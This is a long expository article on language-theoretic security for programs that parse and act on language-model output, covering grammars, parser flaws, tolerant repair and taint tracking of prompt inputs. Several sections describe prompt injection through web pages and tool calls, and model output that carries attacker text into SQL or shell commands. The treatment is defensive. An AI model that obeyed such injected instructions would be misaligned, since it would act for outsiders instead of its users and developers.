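# Language-Theoretic Security for Software That Consumes Language Model Output

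## Recognising input before acting on it

Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language, meaning a precisely defined set of strings. The program checks that an input belongs to the set before any other code works on it, and rejects the input if it does not. The approach began with databases and network protocols. In 2005 Meredith Patterson used it to prevent SQL injection, in which an attacker's text changes the meaning of a database query. She and Len Sassaman started to formalise the general theory in 2009, and with colleagues they published its founding statement, *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, in 2011.

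Software that reads the output of a language model, a system trained to continue text, must also decide whether to act on each string it receives.

### From prompt to action

Suppose someone asks a travel application about the weather in San Francisco. The application assembles a prompt, a long text containing the developer's instructions, the user's question, descriptions of the available functions, and perhaps some fetched web pages. The model extends this text one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text such as a word or part of a word. The new tokens form a string, which a parser turns into a data structure. A consumer (any program that reads model output and acts on it) then uses the structure to query a weather service.

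Von Hippel and Miyazono, in *AI Security is a LangSec Problem* (2025), print a typical tool call, a string of model output that names a function and its arguments for software outside the model to run. Their example names the function get_weather and gives it a location and a flag that requests the forecast. In OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, the application receives the tool call, executes its own code with the arguments, and sends the result back to the model, which then writes the answer for the user.

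A structured output is model output meant to match a declared format, usually JSON (a notation for nested lists and named fields) with a schema that fixes which fields must appear and the type of each. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documentation lists the usual failures as broken JSON syntax, missing fields and inconsistent types. Developers can prevent many of these with constrained decoding, which blocks, at each step of generation, the tokens that would break the format. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* page describes this for the arguments of tool calls. Structured outputs and tool calls were already common by early 2025. Maitai, a company that hosts and routes models, told von Hippel and Miyazono that about 21% of its customers' requests involved structured outputs and about 33% involved tool calls, though that is one vendor's traffic.

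Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model follows although the text's author has no authority to instruct it. For example, a fetched web page might contain a sentence directing the model to call a different function. The model receives the developer's instructions and the web page as a single sequence of tokens, and nothing in that sequence reliably separates instructions from content the model should only read. *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), published by Austria's national computer emergency team, CERT.at, places the problem in an old family of flaws in which software treats data as code.

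### Grammars, recognisers and parsers

The theory starts from an alphabet, a finite set of symbols. For most software this is the 256 possible values of a byte. A language is any set of strings over the alphabet, and since the set may be infinite, nobody can define it by listing its members. A grammar does the job instead, with a finite set of rules that generate every string in the language and no others. Here is a small one for weather requests:

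```
request → "weather " city " " days
city    → letter | letter city
letter  → "a" | "b" | ... | "z"
days    → "1" | "2" | ... | "7"
```

Text in quotation marks stands for itself, the vertical bar means "or", and every other name stands for whatever its own rule generates. The grammar generates "weather paris 3" but not "weather paris 9". It also does not generate "weather paris 3 please", even if the meaning is clear to a person.

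A recogniser is code that checks whether any given string belongs to the language. A parser does this and also builds the structure, here a record with the city "paris" and the number 3. Sassaman and colleagues call the parser security-crucial because it is a recogniser, and the rest of the program will treat whatever it accepts as valid.

An unparser turns a record back into a string for another program. Given the city "new york", an unparser that just joins the fields writes "weather new york 3", which is not in the language because the grammar doesn't allow a space in a city. A correct unparser rejects the record, unless its author changes the grammar to allow it. In a richer language, the joined string may well be valid but mean something nobody intended, which is how forwarding flaws, commonly called injection, arise.

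### How much machinery a language needs

In the 1950s the linguist Noam Chomsky ranked languages by the kind of grammar they require, and computer scientists later matched each rank to the weakest machine that can recognise it. This ranking is called the Chomsky hierarchy, and four examples cover the ranks that matter for security.

| Example | Class | What the recogniser needs |
|---|---|---|
| A date such as 2026-05-21 | Regular | A fixed number of states |
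| Nested JSON | Deterministic context-free | States and a stack |
| A number, then that many characters | Context-sensitive | Working memory that grows with the input |
| A program, valid only if it runs to its end | Recursively enumerable | A general-purpose computer, which may never answer |

A date recogniser needs little more than one state for each of the ten positions. A rule against 30 February adds states but no memory. The weather grammar also needs only a fixed number of states, so a regular expression (the pattern notation built into most programming languages) can check it. If another rule allows a request to take the form "both(", a request, a comma, a request, ")", then requests can contain requests to any depth, and the recogniser has to keep track of how many brackets remain open. No fixed number of states is enough for that, so the recogniser needs a stack, a memory that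 returns the most recent item first.

JSON nests in the same way. *Seventy Years of Parsing* (Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith, 2026) classifies it as context-free but not regular. An application can add its own rules about which fields are valid. A rule that makes a field's validity depend on the enclosing object keeps the language context-free, but one that makes it depend on a distant part of the document probably makes the language context-sensitive.

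Length fields cause more trouble. Lucas and colleagues give the example of a number followed by that many copies of the letter a: "3aaa" is in the language, "2aaa" and "4a" are not. In general form the language is

{ xy | x ∈ L, y ∈ D, f(x) = |y| }

where x is the text of the length field, f converts it to an integer, and |y| is the length of the data that follows. No context-free grammar can express the condition. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 turned on it. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, accepted messages whose stated length exceeded the data they carried, and answered with whatever lay next in memory. An interviewer in *;login:* (2020) puts the mistake compactly: the protocol had two length values, and the code checked one while using the other.

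LangSec researchers recommend that an input language be no more complex than deterministic context-free. Up to that level, an algorithm can decide whether two descriptions define the same language, which matters when two programs have to agree on a message. No such algorithm exists for context-free languages in general. The advice is still current. At the twelfth LangSec workshop, in 2026, Hugo O'Connor presented a message language for software agents that keeps every message deterministic context-free, including extensions that the agents define while running.

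Researchers disagree about which real formats fall below the ceiling. Momot, Bratus and colleagues, in *The Seven Turrets of Babel* (2016), list Protocol Buffers, a data format from Google, among those that can stay below it. Lucas and colleagues put Protocol Buffers above it, along with PNG images and HTTP/1.1 requests, and conclude that the Chomsky hierarchy does not describe the formats people have actually designed. They also point to a newer class, the calc-regular languages, which includes length fields and still allows parsing in time proportional to the length of the input. A length field is therefore beyond context-free grammars but can still be checked quickly. The ceiling seems best treated as a rule of thumb for avoiding languages whose recognisers nobody can verify, since a format just above it may still be manageable.

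The last row of the table describes a harder limit. A parser can determine whether a program is well formed. But whether the program will finish, or leave a certain file alone, depends on its behaviour, and Rice's theorem rules out any procedure that answers such questions for all programs. Lucas and colleagues illustrate this with PDF files, which can contain JavaScript. Checking the script's syntax is tractable, but if "valid" also means that the script runs without error, no recogniser can decide validity for every file.

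### The rule, and how programs break it

Momot and colleagues state the LangSec rule as a standard process in which developers define the acceptable input, preferably with a grammar, make that language as simple as the task allows, and validate the whole input with a dedicated parser before using any of it. Sassaman and colleagues favour simplicity because an attacker may use any computing power that a parser exposes to its input. They treat that power as a privilege, which designers should grant as sparingly as access to files.

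The application first parses the weather request as JSON. It then checks the result against a schema, because the language of all JSON documents is far larger than the language of acceptable weather requests. The schema has four rules: the function must be one that the application offers, the location must be a string of limited length, the forecast flag must be true or false, and no other field may appear. No code contacts the weather service until both steps succeed. Some checks can wait until the parser has finished, such as verifying a digital signature, which would be impractical to write as a grammar.

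If either step fails, the application rejects the whole input. Momot and colleagues warn against dropping the bad part or adding a missing end marker, because attackers have long used such corrections to turn inert text into a working attack. Their advice conflicts with the robustness principle, which says to be liberal in what one accepts.

Many programs instead use what LangSec writers call shotgun parsing. Checks are scattered through the code that acts on the input, in the hope that one or another will catch every bad case. Such a weather application might read the function name, open a connection, write a log entry, and only then detect that the location is missing. By that point it has processed part of an invalid input, and its state is hard to predict.

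Full recognition adds overhead. At LangSec (2026), J Peter Brady and Sean Smith reported that validation at every function boundary adds enough of it to deter developers. Their analysis tracks which values pass through a function unchanged and requires a new check only where a value has changed.

### Weird machines

Programmers write each piece of code for conditions that they expect to hold. When an input breaks those conditions, the code keeps running in a state that nobody planned for. *Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) describes how an attacker can then use fragments of the target's own code as the instructions of an accidental computer, a "weird machine", and program it by choosing inputs. An exploit is therefore a program for that machine, and a working exploit proves that the target can carry out a computation its designers believed impossible.

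In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017), Dullien remarks that LangSec authors use the term "weird machine" loosely, and offers a definition. The developer means to build a machine with a set of states and permitted transitions between them. The actual program imitates that machine on a general-purpose processor, which has vastly more states. Some of these represent an intended state, and others occur briefly on the way from one intended state to the next. The rest are weird states. A weird machine emerges when the program's ordinary transitions operate on weird states, with each further input acting as an instruction.

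Dullien's example is a tiny server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of a password and a secret, and returns a secret when given its password. An attacker should be able to do no better than guess a 32-bit number. Dullien wrote the server twice and gave the attacker the unrealistic power to flip a single bit of memory, once, at a time the attacker chooses.

One version keeps its records in linked lists, where each record contains the address of the next. A flipped bit shifts one address by one cell, so the server reads a record from the wrong starting point and treats a stored secret as the password. The server deletes a record after every successful request, and deleting this misaligned one overwrites another user's password with a number the attacker can predict. The attacker submits that number and receives the other user's secret. Apart from the flipped bit, the server has only run its normal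 code on well-formed requests. The other version keeps its records in a flat table. Dullien proves that a flipped bit in this version helps the attacker no more than about 10,000 extra ordinary requests would, which is negligible against four billion possible passwords.

The example shows how little it takes to create a weird machine, but it also shows a limit of LangSec. Every request in the attack is valid and the fault is in memory, so no recogniser would have stopped it. Dullien counts hardware faults and corrupted storage, alongside programming errors, as ways into a weird state. Recognition guards only against the states that invalid input causes, which are a large share of the problem. The LangSec project's home page, *Language-theoretic Security*, makes a stronger claim, presenting the approach as the only path to trustworthy software that takes untrusted inputs. Sassaman and colleagues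 write more cautiously that a provably correct parser greatly reduces what an attacker can reach but does not make the system unexploitable.

### Seven weaknesses and a survey

Experienced code reviewers often have a bad feeling about a parser, but, as Momot and colleagues observe, a feeling is not a finding that anyone can act on. They therefore name seven weaknesses that a reviewer can report before an exploit exists:

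1. Shotgun parsing: input checks lie scattered through code that already acts on the input.
2. Non-minimalist input handling: the parser has more computing power than its language requires, as when the search engine Elasticsearch ran users' query scripts in a full programming language.
3. An input language more complex than deterministic context-free, such as an image format whose instructions move the writing position around in memory.
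4. Differing interpretations of the input: Android's signature checker and its installer once read the same package differently.
5. An incomplete specification, which leaves open what counts as valid or what a valid message means.
6. An overloaded field: in the time protocol NTP, the field that selected a key could also switch authentication off.
7. Permissive processing of invalid input, with Heartbleed as the standard case.

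These categories overlap. For example, Momot and colleagues classify many SQL injection flaws as shotgun parsing because the application never checked the input, which left the database's parser as the only validator.

To test the scheme, they reviewed all 47 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that received a number in the public CVE catalogue between January 2015 and June 2016. They read each report and asked whether the flaw would have arisen if the library's design had avoided all seven weaknesses. They judged 35 (74.5%) avoidable. They attributed 13 of these mainly to shotgun parsing and 11 to the processing of invalid input, which leaves 11 for the other weaknesses. The other 12 vulnerabilities were outside the method's scope and mostly concerned cryptography or concurrency (the timing of operations that run side by side).

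These judgements were made in hindsight by people with a method to recommend, and the paper describes no independent raters. They concern a hypothetical version of the library that nobody built. Once a fix is public, it is much easier to see that an earlier check would have caught the bad input than to say whether the programmers would have written that check correctly, or what new bugs a redesigned parser would have introduced. The paper also covers only eighteen months of a single library, much of whose work is reading certificates and protocol messages, so the 74.5% figure should not be generalised to other software.

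The survey is better evidence about where the flaws were. OpenSSL exists to do cryptography, but most of its reported vulnerabilities in that period came from reading input. Readers can check this against the public reports, and it holds even if they reclassify several cases. According to the survey, none of the 47 cases came from an input language above deterministic context-free, although OpenSSL is not immune to such flaws. The limit on input-language complexity, the most distinctive part of the theory, therefore explains none of the cases in this sample. Failures to follow the two simplest pieces of advice (validate in a separate stage, reject what fails) account for 24 of the 35 avoidable cases.

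Later evidence has the same weakness. Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues (2021), in *What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate*, sorted input-handling exploits from the summer of 2020 by root cause, including some in a network stack more than twenty years old. They too are LangSec researchers who worked backwards from known flaws. A fairer test would have two teams write parsers for the same format, one by the LangSec rule and one in the usual way, and then give both parsers to the same testers for the same length of time.

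## Why model output counts as untrusted input

In *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, von Hippel and Miyazono apply the LangSec rule to software built around language models. They argue that a program should check model output against a formal definition before acting on it, because outsiders can influence what a model writes, software interprets the result, and developers can specify which results are acceptable.

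Von Hippel and Miyazono compare this with two other defences: alignment, in which the system comes to understand what people want and acts accordingly, and review, in which a person approves every output. They doubt that AI companies have a robust way to achieve alignment in time, and they expect outputs to become too complex for people to review. Their conclusion doesn't depend on either forecast, because an application can check the form of an output with little effort, whatever other defences the application has.

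### Outsiders can influence the output

Many prompts contain text written by strangers. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) lists documents, web pages, emails and images among the outside inputs to agents (models that call tools repeatedly to complete a task). Any of these may contain a prompt injection. An attacker may also plant text in a model's training data, which is called data poisoning.

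An attacker who writes a web page for a model to read has less control than one who attacks a server directly and chooses every byte it receives. The page has to get the model to produce the harmful string, and the model may paraphrase the page, ignore it or refuse. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,119 cases in which an open-source program inserts a value into a prompt. The value left some trace in the output 93% of the time, and in a third of all cases the model copied whole phrases from it. An attacker who needs an exact string therefore often has a way to get it through.

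Those values were ordinary, and models resist many hostile ones. When the same researchers tried to reproduce past prompt injection reports against OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, only six still worked, because safety training had stopped the rest. The premise still holds, since it requires only that outsiders sometimes succeed.

### Software interprets it

Structured outputs and tool calls rarely occurred in the same request in Maitai's traffic, so together they accounted for about half of all requests. Von Hippel and Miyazono present Maitai's figures in their talk slides as shares of AI products, which is a different quantity because one customer can send a large part of a host's requests.

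Von Hippel and Miyazono also surveyed five founders anonymously through the startup investor Y Combinator's private network. Four used structured outputs or a special-purpose language, and one had written a custom parser. Four had security concerns, and none let an AI system change production software on its own. The researchers rightly call the survey anecdotal. Even if the five founders were a random sample, a result of four out of five would be compatible with a true share from about 28% to 99%.

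Neither source counts attacks or describes how well consumers check their input. Von Hippel and Miyazono say that developers usually parse structured outputs in the same place as the main application logic, without isolation, and that tools typically run on the same server, but they don't measure how common this is. Xu and colleagues offer more direct evidence from 62 Python files that call a model and also contain a dangerous operation, such as running a shell command or a database query. Three reviewers judged that an attacker's text could pass through the model and reach that operation in 22 of the files. Seven of these allowed code injection, seven SQL injection and five command injection. Because the researchers chose files with dangerous operations, 22 out of 62 isn't a rate for software in general, but the result does show that real programs interpret model output in the way the premise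 describes.

OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks security risks, keeps "improper output handling" in its 2026 list for language model applications, but Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* reports that it fell to tenth place while "excessive agency" rose to third. A ranking is relative, so the fall could mean that developers now handle output better or just that they have given models more tools to misuse.

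### The acceptable outputs can be specified

This premise is easy to accept for the weather request, where four rules are enough. Von Hippel and Miyazono give harder examples in their slides. In one, a model returns code and a list of imports, which has to include every package the code uses. In another, every link in a block of HTML has to match an entry in a separate list of addresses. A schema that describes each field separately can't express these rules, so the developer has to write code that parses one field and compares it with the other. This check works for most programs, but it fails if the model's code works out a package's name only when it runs.

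Some requirements span multiple tool calls, so a grammar for a single call can't express them. For example, one sample policy limits the weather tool to 100 queries per second, and the application needs a counter to enforce it.

Free text is the hardest case. *CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026) points out that no procedure can decide, for every natural-language message, whether it will cause harmful behaviour. A developer can instead define a smaller language that a parser can recognise, although this means rejecting some harmless messages. *CBCL* defines such a language for agents, with eight basic message types and a fixed syntax. But one of those types, used to tell another agent something, can contain a quoted sentence in ordinary English. The parser guarantees only the form of the message around that sentence, so O'Connor excludes the agents' actions and their tools from the security claim.

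Writing the smaller language also takes work. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) describes doing this by hand for each domain as tedious and likely to miss legitimate messages. It instead has a model derive the permitted fields and values from a collection of harmless conversations. A converter then passes on only those fields, however an attacker words the message. But a legitimate value that never appeared in the collection may fail the check, and a permitted value will pass even when it is wrong for the occasion. Because a model wrote the language definition, a person should read it before anyone relies on it.

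The premises therefore support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. If a program interprets model output and someone can specify the acceptable forms, the program should check the output against them. Von Hippel and Miyazono also list political propaganda among the risks of AI systems, but no grammar separates propaganda from other prose. Where enforcing a policy on tools is too hard, they recommend a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a disposable copy of the database, which limits the damage without checking the output against a grammar.

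### The objection that the model is a trusted source

A developer might argue that model output can be trusted because the company chose the model, perhaps trained it, and receives its output over an encrypted connection that authenticates the source. On this view, checking the output is as unnecessary as checking the company's own code for deception.

In the LangSec paper *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle*, Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012) wrote that "authentication is no substitution for recognition". They were discussing programs that trusted data because it came from inside the system, and they agreed with a call to check even the results of local services and the parameters of functions. A LangSec handout likewise counts function parameters among the messages that need correct parsing. Authentication is not enough because it establishes only who sent a string, and a reliable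 sender can pass on unreliable content. For instance, a company's own database returns whatever its customers typed into it. Similarly, a secure connection to a model proves that the model wrote a tool call, but text on a web page may have led the model to write it.

Some developers now extend authentication to the model's inputs. In *Protecting Context and Prompts*, Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) attach a cryptographic record of origin to each prompt and keep the surrounding context in a chain that reveals tampering. Together with policy rules and other defences, these measures detected every attack in tests covering six categories of attack, with no false alarms. An application can use the record of origin to keep unknown sources away from the model. But a genuine, untampered web page may still contain a hostile instruction, and the model may still respond to an authenticated prompt with a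 tool call that is missing a field.

Sassaman and colleagues go too far when they add that trust in data should rest only on recognition. A bank should reject a perfectly formed transfer order if the sender doesn't own the account, and it can't learn who owns the account by checking the order against a grammar. The bank has to check both who is asking and whether the request is well formed.

According to James Wickett, chief executive of the security company DryRun Security, the objection is common in practice. He says in Help Net Security's *LLMs are everywhere in your stack and every layer brings new risk* that the hardest part for many teams is to stop thinking of the model as the brain and to treat it as "untrusted compute".

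### Attacks and ordinary errors

Von Hippel and Miyazono divide the risks into accidental ones, where the system makes a mistake; malicious ones, where somebody manipulates it; and architectural ones, where goals implicit in its design and training diverge from what security requires. A recogniser doesn't need this classification because it checks only the string. If a weather request lacks a location, the application rejects it, whether the model made a mistake or a hostile page caused the omission. The developer can therefore write the check without knowing how often attacks occur or what goals the model has.

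Internet engineers took a similar view in 1989. RFC 1122, a standard for Internet hosts quoted by Sassaman and colleagues, tells programmers to assume that the network is full of malevolent senders. It adds that the most serious problems had come from unforeseen mechanisms set off by improbable events. A parser on the open Internet has never been able to assume anything about its input, so von Hippel and Miyazono are wrong to call parsers for model output fundamentally different from traditional ones on the ground that they "cannot assume anything" about theirs.

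Whether bad output comes from a random error or an attack matters for testing. Suppose a consumer crashes on one malformed output in a million. Ordinary use may never produce that output, but an attacker will search for it, so a low error rate in testing is weak evidence of safety under attack. The cause also matters after a rejection, because retrying often fixes a random error but leaves a hostile page in the prompt. The recogniser accepts valid output that names the wrong city, whatever the cause.

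### Whether every input taints every output

Much of a typical prompt comes from the developer, and only some of it from strangers. If an application could show that an output depended only on the trusted parts, perhaps it could trust that output too.

Security engineers use taint tracking to follow untrusted data through a program. A taint tracker labels data from an untrusted source, copies the label to every value the program computes from that data, and raises an alarm if labelled data reaches a sensitive operation, known as a sink. For ordinary functions, the tracker analyzes the code to determine which inputs affect the result. It has no such code to analyze for a model call, because the transformation happens in the model's weights.

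That leaves two simple options. The tracker can treat the output as clean and miss every attack that passes through the model, or it can give the output the labels of all the inputs. The second option misses no attacks, but it also labels data that never drew on the untrusted text, a problem known as label creep. Suppose a user asks about the weather in San Francisco while the prompt also contains a fetched page about hotels. The model takes the city from the question, but the tool call still receives the page's label, so an application that blocks labelled calls will soon block nearly every call.

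Attention, the mechanism by which most language models move information between tokens, gives every part of the prompt at least a little weight. Any part might therefore affect the output, and in that sense every input taints every output, but the model doesn't necessarily use every part in a given output. Two research teams led by Zihao Xu tried to estimate which parts a model used. Both worked with placeholders, the slots in a prompt template that a program fills with values such as a user's question or a retrieved document. A placeholder reaches the output if the output reflects its content or a decision based on it.

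### PRISM

PRISM, the method in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, uses only a model's input and output text. Xu and colleagues collected prompts from open-source Python programs, had an AI agent fill the placeholders with plausible values, and ran the prompts. They then defined 25 labels for what the model can do to a value, such as copy it, rephrase it, summarise it, reduce it to a signal like a sentiment score, or leave no trace of it. Three models from different companies labelled all 8,119 pairs of placeholder and output, discussed their disagreements, and kept the labels that at least two supported. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 0.72 on a sample of 200 pairs that two people also labelled.

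PRISM treats a placeholder as blocked only if all its labels indicate that the value had no effect, for example because the model ignored it or refused the request. This was true of 7% of the pairs. For the other 93%, a second model reads the program and judges whether the output can reach the sink.

The researchers tested the whole procedure on 353 pairs of placeholder and sink from the 62 files with dangerous operations. Reviewers who didn't see the labels had decided that an attacker could reach the sink in 110 of these pairs. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that are correct, recall is the share of real flows that the method finds, and F1 is an average of the two that is high only if both are high.

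| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every output as tainted | 31.2% | 100% | 47.5% |
| One model judges everything (best of four models) | 58.1% | 68.2% | 62.8% |
| PRISM (best of four models) | 72.5% | 93.6% | 81.7% |

PRISM cuts the false alarms from 243 to about 39, but it misses 7 of the 110 real flows, and with the other three models it misses 11 to 13. Xu and colleagues attribute most of the misses to the step that reads the program. Some labels are also wrong. The reviewers thought an attacker could reach the sink in four of 30 pairs labelled "ignored", although PRISM may have caught some of these through a placeholder's other labels.

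A label also describes what the model did with one particular value, usually a harmless one, while the reviewers considered what could happen if an attacker chose the value. A model that ignores a page about hotels may not ignore it after someone adds an instruction to the page.

### Sightline

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, look inside the model instead. Their tool runs a recorded prompt and output through the model once and measures how much attention the output pays to each placeholder. For a single attention head (one of the many parallel units that compute attention) at one position in the output, the measure is

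m(S) = Σ aᵢ, summed over every token i in S

where S is the set of tokens in the placeholder and aᵢ is the weight that the head gives to token i. Xu and colleagues prove that a small change in a placeholder can affect the output only through attention that reads it. The converse fails, because a head may read a placeholder heavily and contribute nothing to the result. They therefore train a simple statistical classifier, on labelled examples, to tell which patterns of reading amount to use.

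The classifier scores each placeholder, and Sightline declares that a placeholder had no effect if its score is below a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers take n groups of related code repositories and draw one real flow at random from each. If α is the share of real flows they are willing to miss, the threshold is the k-th smallest score among those flows, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. With 1,000 groups and α at 1%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. If a new case comes from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the score of a real flow in it has at most a 1% chance of falling below the threshold.

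Xu and colleagues tested Sightline with four open models on 2,103 groups of repositories that were not in its training data. In this collection, 12–14% of placeholders did not reach the output. At the 1% setting, Sightline missed about 1% of real flows and removed 43.9% to 65.6% of the spurious ones, depending on the model. The best competing method for each model removed 22.4% to 37.7%. As in the PRISM study, AI models filled in the values and supplied the reference labels, so the percentages measure agreement with those labels.

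Another test ran Sightline on an agent under attack, using 120 tool-call turns from a standard benchmark and a looser setting of 5%. Sightline removed half of the label creep. When it was combined with a rule that blocks consequential calls carrying an untrusted label, none of the 34 attack calls got through. That is encouraging, but zero out of 34 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8%.

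### Skipping a check on the strength of an estimate

Neither method can justify skipping the recogniser. Sightline's 1% is an average over cases that resemble the calibration data, and attackers look for cases that don't. When the researchers set one model's threshold to miss 5% of real flows overall, Sightline missed 10.1% of those in the fifth of outputs where the model was most confident, which tend to be short decisions. Xu and colleagues also construct an example in which a head gives a placeholder about two parts in a billion of its attention, yet changing the placeholder's value reverses the output. They found no real flow with so little attention in their data, but the example shows that low attention doesn't prove a placeholder is harmless.

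Even a perfect estimate wouldn't be enough, because a model can write broken JSON without any outside influence. Skipping validation would also save almost no time, since validating a small JSON object usually takes well under a millisecond. By comparison, Sightline takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per recorded call, or adds about 2% to generation time if it runs alongside the model.

The analysis Brady and Smith presented at LangSec has a sounder reason for skipping a check, which is that the value hasn't changed since it was validated. A model call produces a new string, so its output needs a new check even if every input was valid.

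The estimates are more useful for deciding when to add restrictions beyond the recogniser. If every tool call carries a label, an application that asks the user to confirm labelled calls will ask far too often, and users will learn to approve calls without checking them. Removing half of the unnecessary labels may then be worth a few misses, if a missed call can't do much damage. Reviewers can also use PRISM's labels to decide which code to read first. In its test set, attackers could reach the sink in 52 of the 61 pairs where the model turned a value into program code, but in none of the 11 where it wrote a general summary.

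## Tolerant parsing and the robustness principle

The LangSec rule is to reject any output that fails the check, but many developers prefer to repair it. Models sometimes leave a comma after the last item in a list or put a sentence before the JSON. A tolerant parser corrects these faults. Programmers have argued about this choice since the early Internet, whose designers recommended tolerance in what is now called the robustness principle, or Postel's law.

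### From Postel to RFC 1122

Jon Postel set out the robustness principle in the *Internet Protocol Specification* (1979). Because different people would write the software for different machines and might interpret the specification differently, he advised each program to send only well-formed datagrams (the packets that the protocol carries) but to accept any datagram it could interpret. For example, it should not object to technical errors "where the meaning is still clear". In 1981 *RFC 791*, a later version of the specification, replaced "should" with "must". The TCP specification of the same year shortened the rule to being conservative in what you do and liberal in what you accept, and omitted the condition about clear meaning.

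*RFC1122* (1989), a technical standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), kept the slogan but added cautions, including the warning about malevolent senders. It gives a modest example of tolerance, in which a program that receives a fifth error code when the specification defines only four may log the unknown code but must not fail. It also recommended logging strange events and urged vendors to ship default settings that follow the official protocol, even where other settings would work better with faulty software. The text offers little support for silently guessing what a malformed message meant.

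### "Be definite about what you accept"

Sassaman and colleagues argued in 2012 that programmers had misread Postel. One mistake was to think that the principle obliges a program to accept messages of any complexity. Under RFC 1122, software should deal with every conceivable error, but no program can do that if the input language is complex enough. The other mistake was to treat the principle as permission to silently fix ambiguous messages, although Postel's condition about clear meaning, read strictly, forbids it.

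Their main argument is that nobody can tell whether a faulty message is "clear" by looking at it alone, because that depends on which other messages it could be confused with. Suppose a weather service receives a request for "pari". The meaning is obvious if Paris is the only city it covers with a similar name, but not if it also covers Bari, which is also one letter away. Clarity is therefore a property of the whole language, and languages that are easy to parse are more likely to have it. Length fields make clarity less likely, because one damaged digit can make a program misread everything after it. The IETF's unknown error code is harmless because it occupies a field of fixed size and doesn't change how the program reads the rest of the message.

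Sassaman and colleagues proposed replacing the liberal half of the slogan with "Be definite about what you accept". A definite language can still allow variation. A developer can accept both the number 3 and the word "three" for the length of a forecast, as long as the grammar lists both forms and gives each a single meaning. The paper is an essay and contains no measurements. Its historical evidence is that early implementations of the Internet Protocol were vulnerable to attacks on their packet parsers and eventually dropped many optional features.

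### Extension and entrenchment

Allman (2011) drew on experience developing the mail server Sendmail to defend a middle position in *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered*. Suppose version 1 of a protocol has a spare field that senders must set to zero. If every receiver rejects messages where this field isn't zero, a later version can hardly use it, because old receivers will refuse the new messages. Receivers should therefore ignore the field. But then a careless sender can leave random data in it for years, and nobody will notice until a new version gives the field a meaning.

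Allman would tolerate overlong lines in an email but not stray characters in a security certificate. Tolerance caused problems in Sendmail, which added the local domain name to addresses that had none. This usually worked inside a company but failed at hosting services, and it left developers with little reason to fix their faulty mail programs. Allman concluded that the robustness principle should be "applied in moderation".

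The argument from extension is weaker for model output. The developer usually writes the schema and sends it with each request, so the sender and the receiver can change versions together. The argument still partly applies when an application stores old outputs or passes them to services that other teams maintain.

*Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023), an Internet Architecture Board document published as RFC 9413, accepts that software should survive defects and attacks, but no longer regards tolerance of unexpected input as best practice in all situations. Once receivers tolerate an error, senders that make it can spread. New receivers must then tolerate it too, and the error becomes part of the protocol in practice. In TLS, which encrypts web connections, some widely used servers dropped the connection if a client's first message ended with an empty extension. The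 specification allowed such messages, but client developers had to learn about the bug and avoid triggering it.

According to Thomson and Schinazi, protocols tend to settle into one of two stable states. If most receivers are strict, a faulty new implementation fails at once and its developer fixes it, but if most are permissive, new implementations have to be permissive too. They therefore recommend treating errors as fatal, reporting them with informative messages, and regularly maintaining the specification. They limit this advice to software that people can update. The board approved the document, but not unanimously, because some engineers doubted that the advice applied so broadly.

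*Springdrift* (2026), which describes a runtime for model-based agents, similarly argues that JSON repair rules accumulate as special cases and silently accept the output as the model gradually changes field names or nesting. The paper doesn't measure this drift, but developers have reason to worry about it. Of the nine hosted models that Verma (2026) tested in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, six had names that identified a service rather than a fixed version, so a vendor could change the model without changing its name. A strict parser would turn a change of format into visible errors, while a tolerant one might hide it until a repair goes wrong.

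### Repair by the cheapest edit

Several tools now repair model output. *GutenOCR* (2026) describes one of them, the library json_repair, as handling unbalanced brackets, missing commas, comments and text around the JSON. The paper used it to evaluate systems that locate text in images, and then normalised the result further. It treated any field whose name contained "box" as box coordinates, and moved any coordinate that fell outside the image to the image's edge. This helps when comparing models that use different formats, but moving a coordinate also turns an impossible value into a plausible one.

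BAML, a programming language for applications that call models, has a more systematic method called Schema-Aligned Parsing. Gupta, in *Prompting vs JSON Mode vs Function Calling vs Constrained Generation vs SAP*, cites Postel's law as a key inspiration. The parser looks for the cheapest edit that makes the model's text fit the schema. If w is the text, L is the set of texts that fit, and c(w, x) is the cost of changing w into x, the parser chooses

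x* = argmin c(w, x), over all x in L

The simplest cost function is the Levenshtein distance, which counts the characters one has to insert, delete or substitute. BAML uses its own, which takes the schema into account.

Some of the repairs Gupta lists only affect notation, such as adding a missing comma or quotation mark. Others involve a decision about content. BAML can correct a misnamed field, remove a field that isn't in the schema, convert a fraction to a decimal, or choose one object when the model wrote several. An unexpected field may be noise, but it may also contain an important condition.

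A parser that followed the formula literally would never reject anything, because every text has a nearest valid text. It would turn even an apology from the model into an object. A practical parser therefore needs a maximum edit distance. It then accepts every text within that distance of a valid one, and a developer can't tell from the schema alone which texts those are.

### One comma, two numbers

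Suppose the schema says that an amount must be a number, and the model writes:

```
{"amount": 1,500}
```

This isn't valid JSON, because a field name has to follow the comma. Two simple edits fix it:

| Edit | Resulting text | Value | Levenshtein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the comma | 1500 | Fifteen hundred | 1 |
| Replace the comma with a point | 1.500 | One and a half | 1 |

The schema accepts both 1500 and 1.500 as repairs of 1,500, and their edit costs are equal, but the first value is a thousand times the second. The right choice depends on where the number came from, because American writers use the comma to separate thousands and German invoices use it as the decimal mark. The model may have copied the figure from either. Plain edit distance also gives the same cost to 10500, which replaces the comma with a zero.

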